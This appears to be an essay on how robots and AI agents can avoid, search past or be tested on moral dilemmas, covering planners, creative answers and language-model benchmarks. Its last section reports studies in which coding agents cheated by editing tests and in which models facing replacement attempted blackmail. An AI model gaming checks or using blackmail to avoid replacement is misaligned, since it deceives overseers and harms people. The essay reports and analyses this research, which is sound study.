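A driving example with invented values shows how an earlier choice can decide whether there is a conflict at all. A driverless car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance at speed v, in metres per second, is

0.5v + v²/14.

A child steps out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead of a car. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car needs 9.1 metres to react and brake, so it stops with almost three metres to spare. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it needs 6.9 metres to react and 13.8 to brake, or 20.7 metres in all. Its norms and brakes are the same, but at this speed it faces a dilemma because it cannot stop in time. If it only brakes, it hits the child at about 40 km/h, and if it swerves, it may hit a cyclist in the next lane.

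The highest speed from which the car can stop within 12 metres is about 36 km/h. To slow to that speed gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², it must start braking roughly 24 metres, or two seconds, before the point where a child might appear 12 metres ahead. A planner with a one-second horizon would have to brake harder. A planner that reacts only to children it can already see will not slow down until one appears.

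The example also helps test who has Marcus's duty. One way is to look back through the events for everyone who could have kept it possible to satisfy both norms and had reason to foresee the conflict.

The car passes this test if its model includes the possibility of hidden children, because it could have slowed down. Whether a car can have duties in the full moral sense is a separate question. For engineering purposes, it is enough that the planner can lower the car's speed in response to the risk. If the model leaves out that possibility, the car had no reason to slow down, and under this test the manufacturer that supplied the model is responsible.

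The manufacturer could also try to give the car more feasible options, as Van den Hoven and colleagues recommend, but neither faster reactions nor stronger brakes would be enough alone. Even with no reaction delay, the car would need 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it has only 12. With the half-second delay, it would have to brake at about 19 m/s² to stop in that distance, far beyond what ordinary tyres can do. A sensor on a lamp post could detect the child behind the parked cars and alert the car when it was 21 metres away, which is just enough distance to stop. The manufacturer can't put sensors on lamp posts by itself, so part of the duty may fall on the city, which also decides where cars may park.

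If the operator (the company that runs the car) sets a timetable that the car can meet only at 50 km/h, then before the trip begins it has already removed the option of slowing down. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* similarly argues that moral conflicts often result from recent bad decisions, and that governments made dilemmas more likely in the pandemic by cutting health budgets beforehand.

Van den Hoven and colleagues put the duty on engineers and others who develop technology. They call it a "meta-task responsibility", an obligation to make sure that a product's users can do what they ought to do. This fits the manufacturer well but the operator less well, because the operator can bring the conflict back by asking too much of a well-designed car. The duty therefore seems to fall on several parties, each responsible for the part it controls. A robot can meet only the part that its designer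 has given it the information and actions to meet.

### Do driverless-car dilemmas matter?

Many papers about driverless cars begin when a crash is already unavoidable and the car must choose between victims. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that such dilemmas miss the ordinary complexity of driving, and that cars need something closer to the practical judgement of a good driver. Even *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which studies how people judge these dilemmas, concedes that they largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face every day. It recommends research on likelier questions, such as how aggressively a car should drive in heavy traffic, or whether it should speed when a passenger is seriously ill. It also points out that these studies treat the outcome of each option as certain, while on a real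 road the outcomes would be uncertain.

Davnall (2019) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. She argues that because a car in such a situation will have limited information, the physics of braking and tyre grip make it always less risky to brake in a straight line than to swerve. If she is right, the faster car should brake, and its designers don't need a theory about whether to hit a child or a cyclist. But the car would still hit the child at 40 km/h, so the case for driving more slowly remains.

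On the other side, *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* argues that driverless cars will never avoid every accident, however reliable they are, because they share the road with pedestrians, human drivers and animals whose behaviour is hard to predict. Designers therefore have to program how a car handles accidents. If the child had stepped out 3 metres ahead, the car could not have stopped even at 30 km/h. To stop in that distance, it would have had to be travelling at about 14 km/h.

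Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". He also notes that people in the dispute have different dilemmas in mind. Some mean cases in which the car must harm at least one person, while others mean choices in normal driving, such as how heavily to brake.

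This last distinction matters for prevention, because preventing a dilemma of the first kind usually leaves the designer with one of the second kind. Suppose the car carries one passenger along 500 metres of parked cars, which takes 36 seconds at 50 km/h and 60 seconds at 30 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead on one trip in a million, a fleet that always drives at 30 km/h adds about 278 days of travel time for each such collision it prevents. Most people would probably accept that. If it happens on one trip in a billion, the added time is about 760 years, and people may disagree. The designer still has to weigh harm to a child against burdens on others, but the choice is now between a small risk and a small delay on every trip, and there is time to discuss it before anyone is in danger.

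If emergencies are rare, there is therefore less reason to program detailed choices between victims, as the critics say, but preventing each one also takes more cautious driving. Someone who wants cars to avoid dilemmas by driving cautiously still needs a view on how much caution is worthwhile.

### What caution costs

Robots that work among people also have to work more slowly to avoid conflicts. *Time-Optimal Path Tracking with ISO Safety Guarantees* (2023) considers a robot that must be at rest before a person can touch it. It proves that if the robot moves any faster than the paper's method recommends, some human movement would lead to a collision while the robot is still moving. To run the same robot faster, a factory has to assume that people will not make certain movements, or give up the guarantee.

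In practice, robots may be slower than necessary because finding the inevitable collision states exactly is hard. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximate methods either are overly conservative or fail to provide proper guarantees. An overly conservative method rejects some states from which the robot could have escaped. The paper adds that safety cannot be ensured forever in general, although it achieves this in two special cases.

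Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, in a crowd, so many states can count as inevitable collisions that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They replace the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how likely a collision is from each state, taking into account how people react to the robot. The robot can then move through the crowd if its operator accepts some risk of collision.

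A robot that plans around norms could use the same method, with a limit on the probability of each kind of violation. If taking a second package means a 2% chance that one of the two will be late, the hospital robot might accept lunch trays but refuse blood. With a limit of zero, it would refuse a second package almost every time, and nurses would end up carrying many packages that it could have delivered on time.

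## How can a robot find an action it was not given?

Planning ahead will not prevent every conflict, so a robot sometimes has to look for another action after its planner has reported a forced violation. Scheutz and Malle, whose care robot cannot reach its supervisor, began to build such a search into their own robot software. They modified the Action Manager, the component that carries out action scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Each script now comes with a set of forbidden actions, which can change with the context. The Action Manager treats each action in the script as follows:

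1. Check whether the action is in the forbidden set. If not, carry it out.
2. If it is, search for a substitute that is not in the set. This can include asking the task planner for a completely different plan.
3. If there is no substitute, consult the moral reasoner, a separate program that the robot may or may not have, about overriding the ban. An override might be justified because leaving the action undone would be morally worse.
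4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, carry out the action but leave it in the forbidden set.
5. Otherwise, the script fails.

An override applies to one occasion only, because the action stays in the forbidden set. The Action Manager also records where it looked for alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed an override, so a supervisor can check the record afterwards.

The care robot's forbidden set includes giving a painkiller without permission. If its repertoire includes helping the patient into a more comfortable position, the search in step 2 could find that action. Scheutz and Malle don't specify how much of the original purpose a substitute must achieve. If any relief counts, the robot moves the patient and never consults the moral reasoner, however little the move helps. If only full relief counts, it goes on to consider an override. A robot with no moral reasoner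 reaches step 5 and leaves the patient in pain without comparing that outcome with giving the drug.

Scheutz and Malle let designers forbid states as well as actions, since it is often easier to name a state than to list every action that could lead to it. This is especially useful for a robot that finds new actions, because the ban covers actions that nobody thought of. The check is harder, though, because the software has to work out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, and if the goal doesn't imply one, the reasoning may never end. Scheutz and Malle leave open how to limit it.

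They present all this as a first step and report no tests. The search also covers only actions and plans that the robot's existing model allows.

### Changing the description of the problem

In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues describe a procedure that changes the model itself. They represent a dilemma as a set of "moral situations", one for each way of responding. Each consists of a planning task, a plan that solves it, and numerical values for actions and facts. The planning task contains the usual facts, actions, start state and goal, plus events that happen at set times whatever the robot does.

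The worked example is the Lying Dilemma. A robot in the home of Mr Smith, a sick elderly man, has to get him to exercise more. He is very hard to motivate, so the robot considers telling him, falsely, that its employer will fire it if it fails. The model has two facts, "motivated" and "healthy", both false at the start. Lying makes Mr Smith motivated. If he is motivated at time 1, an event makes him healthy. Lying has a value of −1, good health 3 and poor health −3. The robot can either lie or do nothing.

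Lindner and colleagues test each plan against three principles. The deontological principle forbids any plan that contains an action with a negative value, so the robot may do nothing but may not lie. The utilitarian principle permits a plan only if it ends in a state at least as good as any other the robot could reach, so the robot must lie. The third principle, inspired by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, forbids a plan that ends with a bad fact if another plan would avoid that fact, so it also permits only the lie.

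If the robot's principle permits at least one of the plans, the robot chooses a permitted plan. If the principle forbids them all, the robot can give a fatalistic answer, that any plan will do because none is permissible, or a creative answer, in which the procedure alters the situation until it contains a permissible plan. By these definitions, none of the three principles would trigger a creative answer in the Lying Dilemma, because each permits one of the two plans. A robot that had to satisfy both the deontological and Asimovian principles would need a creative answer, because together they forbid lying and doing nothing.

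Lindner and colleagues list four possible changes, and they differ in whether they give the robot anything new to do.

**Adding an action** can produce a real option. In the Lying Dilemma, the new action is to remind Mr Smith how great life is with his grandchildren. This has a value of 0 and motivates him, so it satisfies all three principles. But the model assumes that the reminder always works, while the story describes a man who is very hard to motivate. Suppose the reminder works with probability p, the lie always works, and the robot adds up all the values. The lie scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the reminder scores 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, so the reminder is better only if p is above five in six. A robot with enough time could try the reminder first and lie only if it fails. Even if the reminder always works, the utilitarian principle still permits the lie, because it compares only final states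 and both plans end with Mr Smith motivated and healthy.

**Postponing an event** might mean a runaway trolley moves more slowly, which leaves time for a rescue. This helps if the robot can slow the trolley, or if the first estimate of its speed was too high. Otherwise the robot has solved an easier problem than the one it faces.

**Adding a variable** is useful if the variable records a relevant fact that the model left out. Lindner and colleagues instead add a variable for universal health insurance to the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must either steal medicine or let his seriously ill wife die. Insurance might have prevented the dilemma, but Heinz cannot use it now. Lindner and colleagues see dilemmas as tragedies for which society is often to blame, and they want creative answers to help prevent future ones. This resembles Marcus's duty to arrange things so that duties do not conflict,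 and it is better advice for a government than for a robot that must act immediately.

**Changing a moral value** means explaining that a bad consequence is less bad than the robot's values implied. If the robot raises the value of lying from −1 to 0, its deontological principle permits the lie, but Mr Smith still hears the same lie. The new value may be right if the designer made a mistake. Otherwise the change weakens the moral code in the way Hansson warned about, so only people should make such changes.

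The procedure also depends on people to think of the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they had to model both the original situations and the creative ones by hand, and they leave generating them automatically to future work. In the Lying Dilemma, a researcher thought of the reminder, which the software can then verify is permissible.

### Do people like creative answers?

One objection to creative answers is that they change the rules to avoid the question. Lindner and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 200 participants aged 18 to 66, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each participant read one of three dilemmas, then watched four videos in which a robot called Immanuel gave a fatalistic, a utilitarian, a deontological and a creative answer.

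One group read the Lying Dilemma. In the Coal Dilemma, a robot controls the rail switches in a mine. Four miners are in a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them. The robot can save them by switching the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. In the Child Dilemma, a robot is looking after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated unsuitable for children under twelve. All the other children have seen it, but the parent has forbidden it.

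The table shows which answer participants preferred.

| Dilemma | Participants | Fatalistic | Utilitarian | Deontological | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 64 | 14% | 19% | 6% | 61% |
| Lying | 73 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 78% |
| Child | 63 | 3% | 17% | 49% | 30% |

In the Child Dilemma, almost half preferred the deontological answer, which was to obey the parent. Lindner and colleagues had predicted this, because people in an earlier study were very uncertain about the other two dilemmas but not about this one. They suggest that creative answers appeal most when people have no clear preference. The result also fits the distinction between apparent and genuine dilemmas, because a robot that obeys the parent arguably breaks no serious norm.

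Participants liked the creative robot more than some of its answers. It was the most appealing of the four robots in all three groups, chosen by 61% in the Coal Dilemma, 74% in the Lying Dilemma and 43% in the Child Dilemma. Between 71% and 80% of each group picked it as the creative one, and 87.5% of all participants thought the four robots had different personalities. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about their own creativity did not predict which answer they preferred.

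The study shows that people do not generally regard a creative answer as cheating, but it does not test whether such answers would work. Participants judged short videos about invented situations, where nobody had to find out whether Mr Smith cares about his grandchildren. An answer that promises to avoid every harm has an advantage over answers that accept one, but a real robot would often lose that advantage when its idea failed.

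### MacGyver problems

A robot that has to think of the reminder itself has something like a MacGyver problem, which Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) define in *The MacGyver Test* and name after a 1980s television series whose hero escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. They distinguish between a robot's world, which contains every state and action that its sensors and motors allow, and its subdomain, the part of that world it currently knows about. In a MacGyver problem, the robot can reach the goal in its world but not in its subdomain.

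In one of their examples, someone asks a robot to move a block without touching it. The robot can reach for, grasp, lift, carry and release objects, but every plan it knows involves touching the block, so it has no way to do the task. If it moves a nearby towel onto the block, it may discover that one object can cover another. It may also discover that it can push things along the table, which was not among its actions. It can then push the covered block to its destination. The ban on touching works like a norm, and the robot seems forced to violate it because its action model leaves out an option that complies.

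In another example, a robot has to tighten a screw but the screwdriver is missing. Its model allows it to turn screws only with tools designed for them. Sarathy and Scheutz suggest loosening such conditions one at a time and testing the result. If the robot drops the requirement that the object be a tool, it can try a coin. If the screw is too deep for the coin to reach, the robot can hold the coin with pliers.

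A MacGyver problem has a solution by definition. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* suggests treating quasi-dilemmas as a type of MacGyver problem, but this fits only the solvable ones, and the robot can't tell in advance which those are. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that it is decidable whether a problem can be solved, because a program could search the robot's whole world by brute force. They also prove that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In practice, the robot would also need a complete model of its world to run this search, and a robot with such a model would never face a MacGyver problem.

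The definition also limits improvisation, because a robot cannot discover an action that its body does not allow. A hospital robot with no arm, for example, cannot lift a patient. New equipment can make more actions possible. In *VLMgineer* (2025), when a task is beyond the robot's abilities, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) designs a tool and the movements for using it. A program refines the design in simulation before the robot gets the tool.

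### Learning by trial

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) present a method for teaching a robot a missing action through practice. The learning starts when an action in the plan fails or when the planner lacks an action it needs.

One program predicts what each movement will do. The robot receives a reward equal to the square of the prediction error, so it tends to try things whose results it cannot yet predict. Another program compares the facts before and after each change. Facts that change become the effects of a possible new action, and facts that hold every time the change occurs become its preconditions. The planner combines these tentative actions into an imagined plan, and the robot earns a further reward for each step it achieves. The robot stops when the new skill succeeds often enough or it runs out of attempts.

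Suppose a closed door keeps the robot from reaching a table. At first the robot can record only that it can reach anything except the table. Once it has reached the table with the door open, it can record the real precondition, that the door must be open. A robot that stopped after the first failure would have wrongly ruled out the table.

In simulated tests, the method learned faster than earlier systems that combine planning with learning. According to Lorang and colleagues, those systems often need millions of interactions to adapt to even a small change, so a faster method still needs a lot of practice. The care robot, whose patient is in pain, cannot practise like this at the bedside. Learning by trial is better suited to a laboratory or a simulator, where the robot can add actions to its model before it needs them.

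### Language models as a source of ideas

Language models can make this search shorter because their training has already given them a good deal of general knowledge about what things are for. In Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, a language model suggests what might be missing from a household robot's model, and the robot checks each suggestion before relying on it. The system, called HUME, works as follows:

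1. The language model turns an instruction, such as "turn off the living room light", into a formal goal.
2. It compares the goal with the robot's model and proposes hypotheses about missing objects, their properties or the effects of actions. It also proposes how to test each one.
3. The planner marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown. It produces a plan that includes tests, and gives actions that rely on an untested hypothesis a cost of 10 instead of 1.
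4. The robot carries out the plan and uses its camera to check the results.
5. If a hypothesis is false, the language model proposes another and the planner starts again.

In a test in a real home, the robot found two light switches. It pressed one, went to the living room, saw that the light was still on, and went back to press the other. In another demonstration, it had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. The language model predicted that each press of a button would add ten seconds, but the display showed that it added only five, so the planner corrected the number of presses.

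In Xiao and colleagues' simulated experiments, planners that kept their original model consistently failed. Planners that added hypotheses did much better, and those that also tested them did better still. In separate trials, a real robot attempted five tasks three times each. The researchers repeated failed movements until they worked, to measure planning rather than dexterity. Some failures remained, such as when the system mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger.

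With HUME, the robot learns what its basic actions (moving around, picking up, putting down, opening, closing and pressing) do to particular objects, but it gains no new basic actions. This learning could still resolve some conflicts. The care robot might discover that pressing a button on the bed raises the backrest, which eases the pain without a drug. But Xiao and colleagues require the instruction to name every concept missing from the model. If nobody mentions the backrest or a more comfortable position, nothing prompts the language model to look for either.

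In *SCOPE* (2026), an agent decides whether to explore its surroundings for missing objects and properties or to plan with what it already has. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025), several language-model agents revise the planner's description of the problem, and one can ask the user for a missing fact, such as the colour of a block.

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) had a robot find a substitute tool. The robot knew how to pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. They replaced the stick with objects such as crowbars, canes, a selfie stick and a yoga stick. A vision-language model listed features of the hockey stick that might matter, including its length and the angle of its blade. The robot tried altered versions of the stick in simulation to find out which features affected success and what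 limits they had to stay within. It then looked for real objects within those limits.

The method found 90% of the suitable tools for pulling, 40% of those for scooping sweets from a bowl, and 66.7% of the platforms that a four-legged robot could step on to reach a high shelf. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that chose directly from a picture of the objects, found 20% of the pulling tools and none of the scoops or platforms. An older vision model that matches objects to tasks did as well as the new method on the platforms. The comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests that a language model can be useful for generating ideas but unreliable at picking the ones that will work in the physical world.

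Another experiment, in *RobotUse* (2026), removed a tool from an AI agent that controls a robot by calling software tools and looking at camera images. With all its tools, the agent succeeded in 50% of 40 tasks. Without the tool that plans how to grip an object, it succeeded in 37.5% by working out the approach from the images. A rival system's success rate fell from 45% to 17.5%. Without the tool, the agent therefore completed 15 tasks and the rival 7, which is a large advantage but a small sample.

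Despite these results, most planners cannot invent an action. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that alter a planning problem, often because it has no solution. These methods remove actions or change their conditions, effects or costs, but none creates a new action. The survey leaves out systems that learn actions from experience, such as Lorang and colleagues' system. According to the survey, most methods also cannot compare different kinds of change, such as adding an action and relaxing the goal. A robot that seems forced to break a rule needs to make this comparison, because it may have to choose between looking for a new way to do the whole task and doing only part of it.

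Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues used tasks that involved a moral norm. Their systems looked for any action that completed the task, but a robot that seems forced to break a rule needs an action that also breaks no rule. Designers could add the norm to the goal, as in the task of moving the block without touching it. The robot would then test new actions for both success and compliance, if its sensors can detect a violation.

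### When to stop searching

Whichever method a robot uses, it needs a rule for when to stop searching. HUME stops after a set number of attempts. Xiao and colleagues do not let the language model declare a task impossible, because it might end the search too soon. When a robot seems forced to break a rule, the limit should depend on how long its fallback remains available.

Suppose that each second of search finds a clean option, with a cost of 0, with probability 0.05. The fallback has a cost of 10, but the robot loses it after 8 seconds, and the cost is then 50. If the robot searches for n seconds, the expected cost is

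10 × 0.95ⁿ for n up to 8, and 50 × 0.95ⁿ after that.

Searching for eight seconds lowers the expected loss from 10 to about 6.6, but searching for a ninth raises it to about 31.5. The robot should therefore search for up to eight seconds, then carry out the fallback if it has not found a clean option. A ninth second would be justified only if the chance of finding a clean option in that second were above 80%.

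The formula assumes that a clean option exists and that the robot will eventually find it. So if the robot could keep searching after losing the fallback, with the cost still fixed at 50, the expected cost would slowly fall again, reaching 6.4 after 40 seconds. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that a clean option exists, and that if it does, the robot has a 0.1 probability of finding it in each second of searching. The chance of success in the first second is still 0.05. The table compares the two cases.

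| Seconds of search | Expected cost if a clean option certainly exists | Expected cost if there is a 50% chance that one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 28.0 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 25.4 |

In the second case, the expected cost never falls below 25 once the fallback is gone, however long the robot searches. Each second of failed search also lowers the chance that a clean option exists, from 50% at the start to about 30% after eight seconds. A robot that assumes a clean option always exists would search for too long.

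Three details can make the right stopping time earlier than the eighth second:

- The fallback takes time to carry out. If the opportunity closes after 8 seconds and the fallback takes 3, the robot must stop searching after 5, at an expected cost of 7.7.
- Like the train driver, the robot may not know exactly when the opportunity will close. Another second is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the fallback during it is below about 1.3%.
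- Delay may do harm by itself. Each second of search saves at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so if another second of severe pain costs more than that, the robot should act at once.

These values are invented, and real searches can be much slower. Akbulut and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds to assess each object for pulling or scooping and about 120 seconds to assess each platform, although they had not optimised it for speed. At that speed, the robot in the example above would lose its fallback before it had assessed a single stick. It would do better to examine the objects around it when nothing urgent is happening and store the results. Sarathy and Scheutz also want robots to remember what they discover, so that they can solve similar problems faster.

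### When trying things out does harm

Physically trying an action can also make the situation worse. With the costs above, a trial is worthwhile only if it is more than four times as likely to find a clean option as to raise the cost to 50, the same ratio as for the train driver. The robot that pressed the wrong light switch easily met this condition because it could press the switch again. Pressing an unknown button on a patient's infusion pump probably would not meet it.

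Some methods in this section would handle the pump badly if designers used them unchanged. Lorang and colleagues' robot earns rewards for unpredictable results and for progress through its imagined plan, and neither reward includes a penalty for harm. HUME plans as if each hypothesis is true and changes the plan if it turns out to be false. That works well when a wrong guess only means a wasted walk to the kitchen. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be too optimistic when a decision involves risk. If the language model proposes no test for a hypothesis, the system also accepts that hypothesis unchecked.

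Testing ideas in simulation first avoids many of these risks. Akbulut and colleagues still found that differences between the simulation and the real world led to 2 wrong judgements in 24, one about a toy shoe that bent and one about a metal spoon with uneven weight. Their method can also test only the features that the vision-language model suggests, and the model missed about 4% of the relevant ones. At first it left out a tool's weight.

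A wide search may also find an action that the people responsible for the robot would not have approved, so the Action Manager's checks are worth repeating for every new action, whether it comes from a language model or from practice. If nobody has seen the action before, checking for forbidden states is more useful than checking a list of forbidden actions, because the action will not be on the list.

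## Do AI systems look for a way out when a test allows one?

The Action Manager and HUME look for new actions because their designers built the search into them. Many newer agents run on a general-purpose language model that picks actions directly, with no separate search step. Researchers have to test such a model to learn whether it looks for a third option, and the result depends on which answers the test allows.

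Suppose a test describes the care robot's patient and asks two models whether the robot should give the painkiller or withhold it. Both choose to give it in 80 of 100 trials, so they get the same score. If the test had instead asked what the robot should do, one model might still have chosen to give the drug, while the other might have offered to move the patient into a more comfortable position first. A forced choice shows which of two violations a model chooses more often, but not whether it would have found a better option.

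The available options affect people's answers too. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. After he gave people a third option in the trolley problem, to sacrifice themselves, they were much less willing to intervene in the standard case.

### What a dilemma can measure

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks at all. A benchmark is a dataset plus a metric for scoring a system on it. The image benchmark ImageNet works because each picture has a label that makes the system's answer right or wrong. His main example of a moral benchmark is the Moral Machine, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. One of its creators said the game was only meant to describe people's preferences. A month after publishing the results, three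 of the researchers proposed using the data to automate such decisions by a kind of vote.

LaCroix's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against.
2. A moral dilemma has no correct answer, by design. Philosophers use dilemmas to compare reactions, for example to ask why people would divert a trolley but would not push someone in front of it.
3. So researchers use something else as the correct answer, usually what most people in a survey chose.
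4. The score then measures agreement with those people, not whether the system acts ethically.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with people is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this, but his point is that researchers often present a fact about opinion as a fact about ethics. He also grants that dilemmas could serve as a check if philosophers had established one moral theory as correct. Researchers still test models on dilemmas. For example, *CORDA* (2026) gives language models 90 scenarios, including a surgeon who could sacrifice one patient to save five, and scores the answers with a "morality metric". LaCroix's objection applies if readers take a high score to mean that a model chose rightly.

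*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* proposes evaluating machines on cases in which the machine does not know whether it has an option that breaks no norms. This avoids part of LaCroix's problem. If the tester writes down the norms and controls the simulated world, a program can check whether a plan breaks any of them. There is then a correct answer relative to those norms, though someone still has to choose them.

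The proposal leaves the formal definitions to future work. A usable test would also need some unsolvable cases, because if every case had a hidden solution, the test would reward a robot that never stopped searching.

### Adding a compromise to the list

Choi and colleagues tested how people and language models respond when a dilemma offers more options. They used 307 dilemmas, about half from film plots and half from situations an AI agent might face. One version of each dilemma had the two original options, and the other added a compromise and a reframed option. The compromise kept an aim from each side, while the reframed option changed the problem, for instance by bringing in somebody the original options ignored. Thirty-one people took part, in separate groups for the two versions, and five people judged each dilemma. Fifteen language models answered the same questions.

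People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and models chose an added option.

| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Language models (average of 15) | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Across the two columns combined, both people and models chose an added option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the four options would give 50%, and models scored below 50% on the options that people wrote. The models may have been responding more to GPT-5's writing style than to the idea of a third option. Choi and colleagues can't rule this out, because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas.

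The wording of the prompt also mattered. The main prompt told models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, which favours compromises. When the researchers retested twelve models with a neutral prompt, the average rate fell from about 58% to 49%. It fell from 66% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 66% to 62% for GPT-5.

Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more when people choose an added option than when they choose an original one. On the film dilemmas, the models chose an added option in 69% of the cases where people did, and an original option in 50% of the cases where people did. But a model that chose added options 60% of the time without reading the dilemma would agree with people in 60% and 40% of those cases. The models beat that baseline by 9 points on added options and 10 points on original ones,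 so their agreement is no stronger on the added options.

The experiment better supports the narrower point that a two-option test can mislead researchers about a model's values. Choi and colleagues used another language model to label the values behind each choice. With two more options in the film dilemmas, the share of GPT-5's choices that expressed freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for people. A researcher who saw only the two-option answers would have thought GPT-5 gave more weight to freedom.

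*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also found that models' answers depended on the format of the test. It compared how ten models ranked ten values on an abstract questionnaire with how they ranked them in forced choices between conflicting values. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction on a given value. The shift was broadly away from abstract social values and towards practical and personal ones. Neither experiment let models answer in their own words, so neither shows how often a model would propose a third option unprompted.

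### Answers that choose neither option

When a model can answer freely, it may refuse, hedge or ask a question, and researchers have to decide how to count each of these. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put a yes-or-no trolley question to GPT-4o 1,000 times. The model answered yes 303 times and no 207 times. If every answer containing refusal language counts as a refusal, it refused 436 times and gave some other reply 54 times. Under a rule from an earlier study, only 137 answers count as refusals, because some begin with a refusal and then discuss the dilemma anyway.

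Of the clear answers, 59% were yes, but nearly half of all the answers were not clear. The "other" replies include requests to specify which version of the trolley problem the user meant. A careful robot may be right to ask this, yet the coding scheme groups these requests with vague answers.

Some of the vague answers are plainly evasive. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 answers to trolley problems from a small open model. In several, the model wrote that there is no one right answer and that it depends on the person's principles, and chose nothing. In some of these, it still gave its confidence as 8.

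Other refusals are accidents. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that many apparent refusals were answers in the wrong format, and that small changes to the prompt could have a fairly large effect on how often models answered. Refusal rates also differ a lot between models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), eight models had to choose between two actions in dilemmas that stated a person's demographic identity. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 17.0% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in 12.4%, while the other six almost never did.

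Explicitly allowing AI systems to abstain may not change their answers much. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models chose which patient should receive a kidney. The models expressed indecision far less often than people did, even when the task allowed it. A model that rarely hesitates has less reason to look for another option, though hesitation doesn't always lead people to look for one.

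### Tests in which the model acts

All these tests ask for an answer in text, but *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents real tools and tasks they could not complete honestly. In one task, a function's description says it should return 2, but the automatic test expects 3. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed must therefore have broken the rules, for example by editing the test or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

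On the harder set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3, another OpenAI model, 49%. The software required agents to use a fixed number of turns and reported each failed attempt to them. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a short phrase that flagged it for a human and ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

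The original instructions already told agents to stop when a test was flawed, but there was no action that ended the run. This suggests that telling an agent it may stop is less effective than giving it an action for stopping. The findings don't show that agents search for a way out, because the researchers told them exactly what to submit. The result for Claude Opus 4.1 also shows that some agents rarely use a way out even when they have one.

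Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" deliberately limited the options available to models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's emails learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair. It can accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. The researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, where a model might talk to its users or find another path.

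The scenarios deliberately left the model no compromise, as a stress test. Safety training should stop a model from blackmailing anyone even then, so a single scenario in which the training fails is worth knowing about. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that such scenarios are weak evidence of how inclined models are to behave this way, or how often they would do so in the real world, because the blackmail story closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. These positions are compatible, since one failure can show a gap in the training without showing how common such failures are.

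We can learn very little about third options from this design, because a model cannot find an alternative that the researchers have removed. The scenario also does not force a violation. Fortune (2025) described the model in an earlier version of the test as "denied ethical options", but the model could accept replacement without breaking any moral norm. It would only fail to reach its goal. The coding agents could likewise have submitted correct code and failed the test at any point without breaking a rule. Both experiments show how far a model will go to avoid failing, whereas the care robot has to choose between two norms.

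A better experiment for this purpose would restore the missing options one at a time. Researchers could first give the model a colleague to write to, then a manager who can delay the replacement, and record whether it uses them unprompted. Zhong and colleagues did something close to this by running the same tasks with and without the way out.

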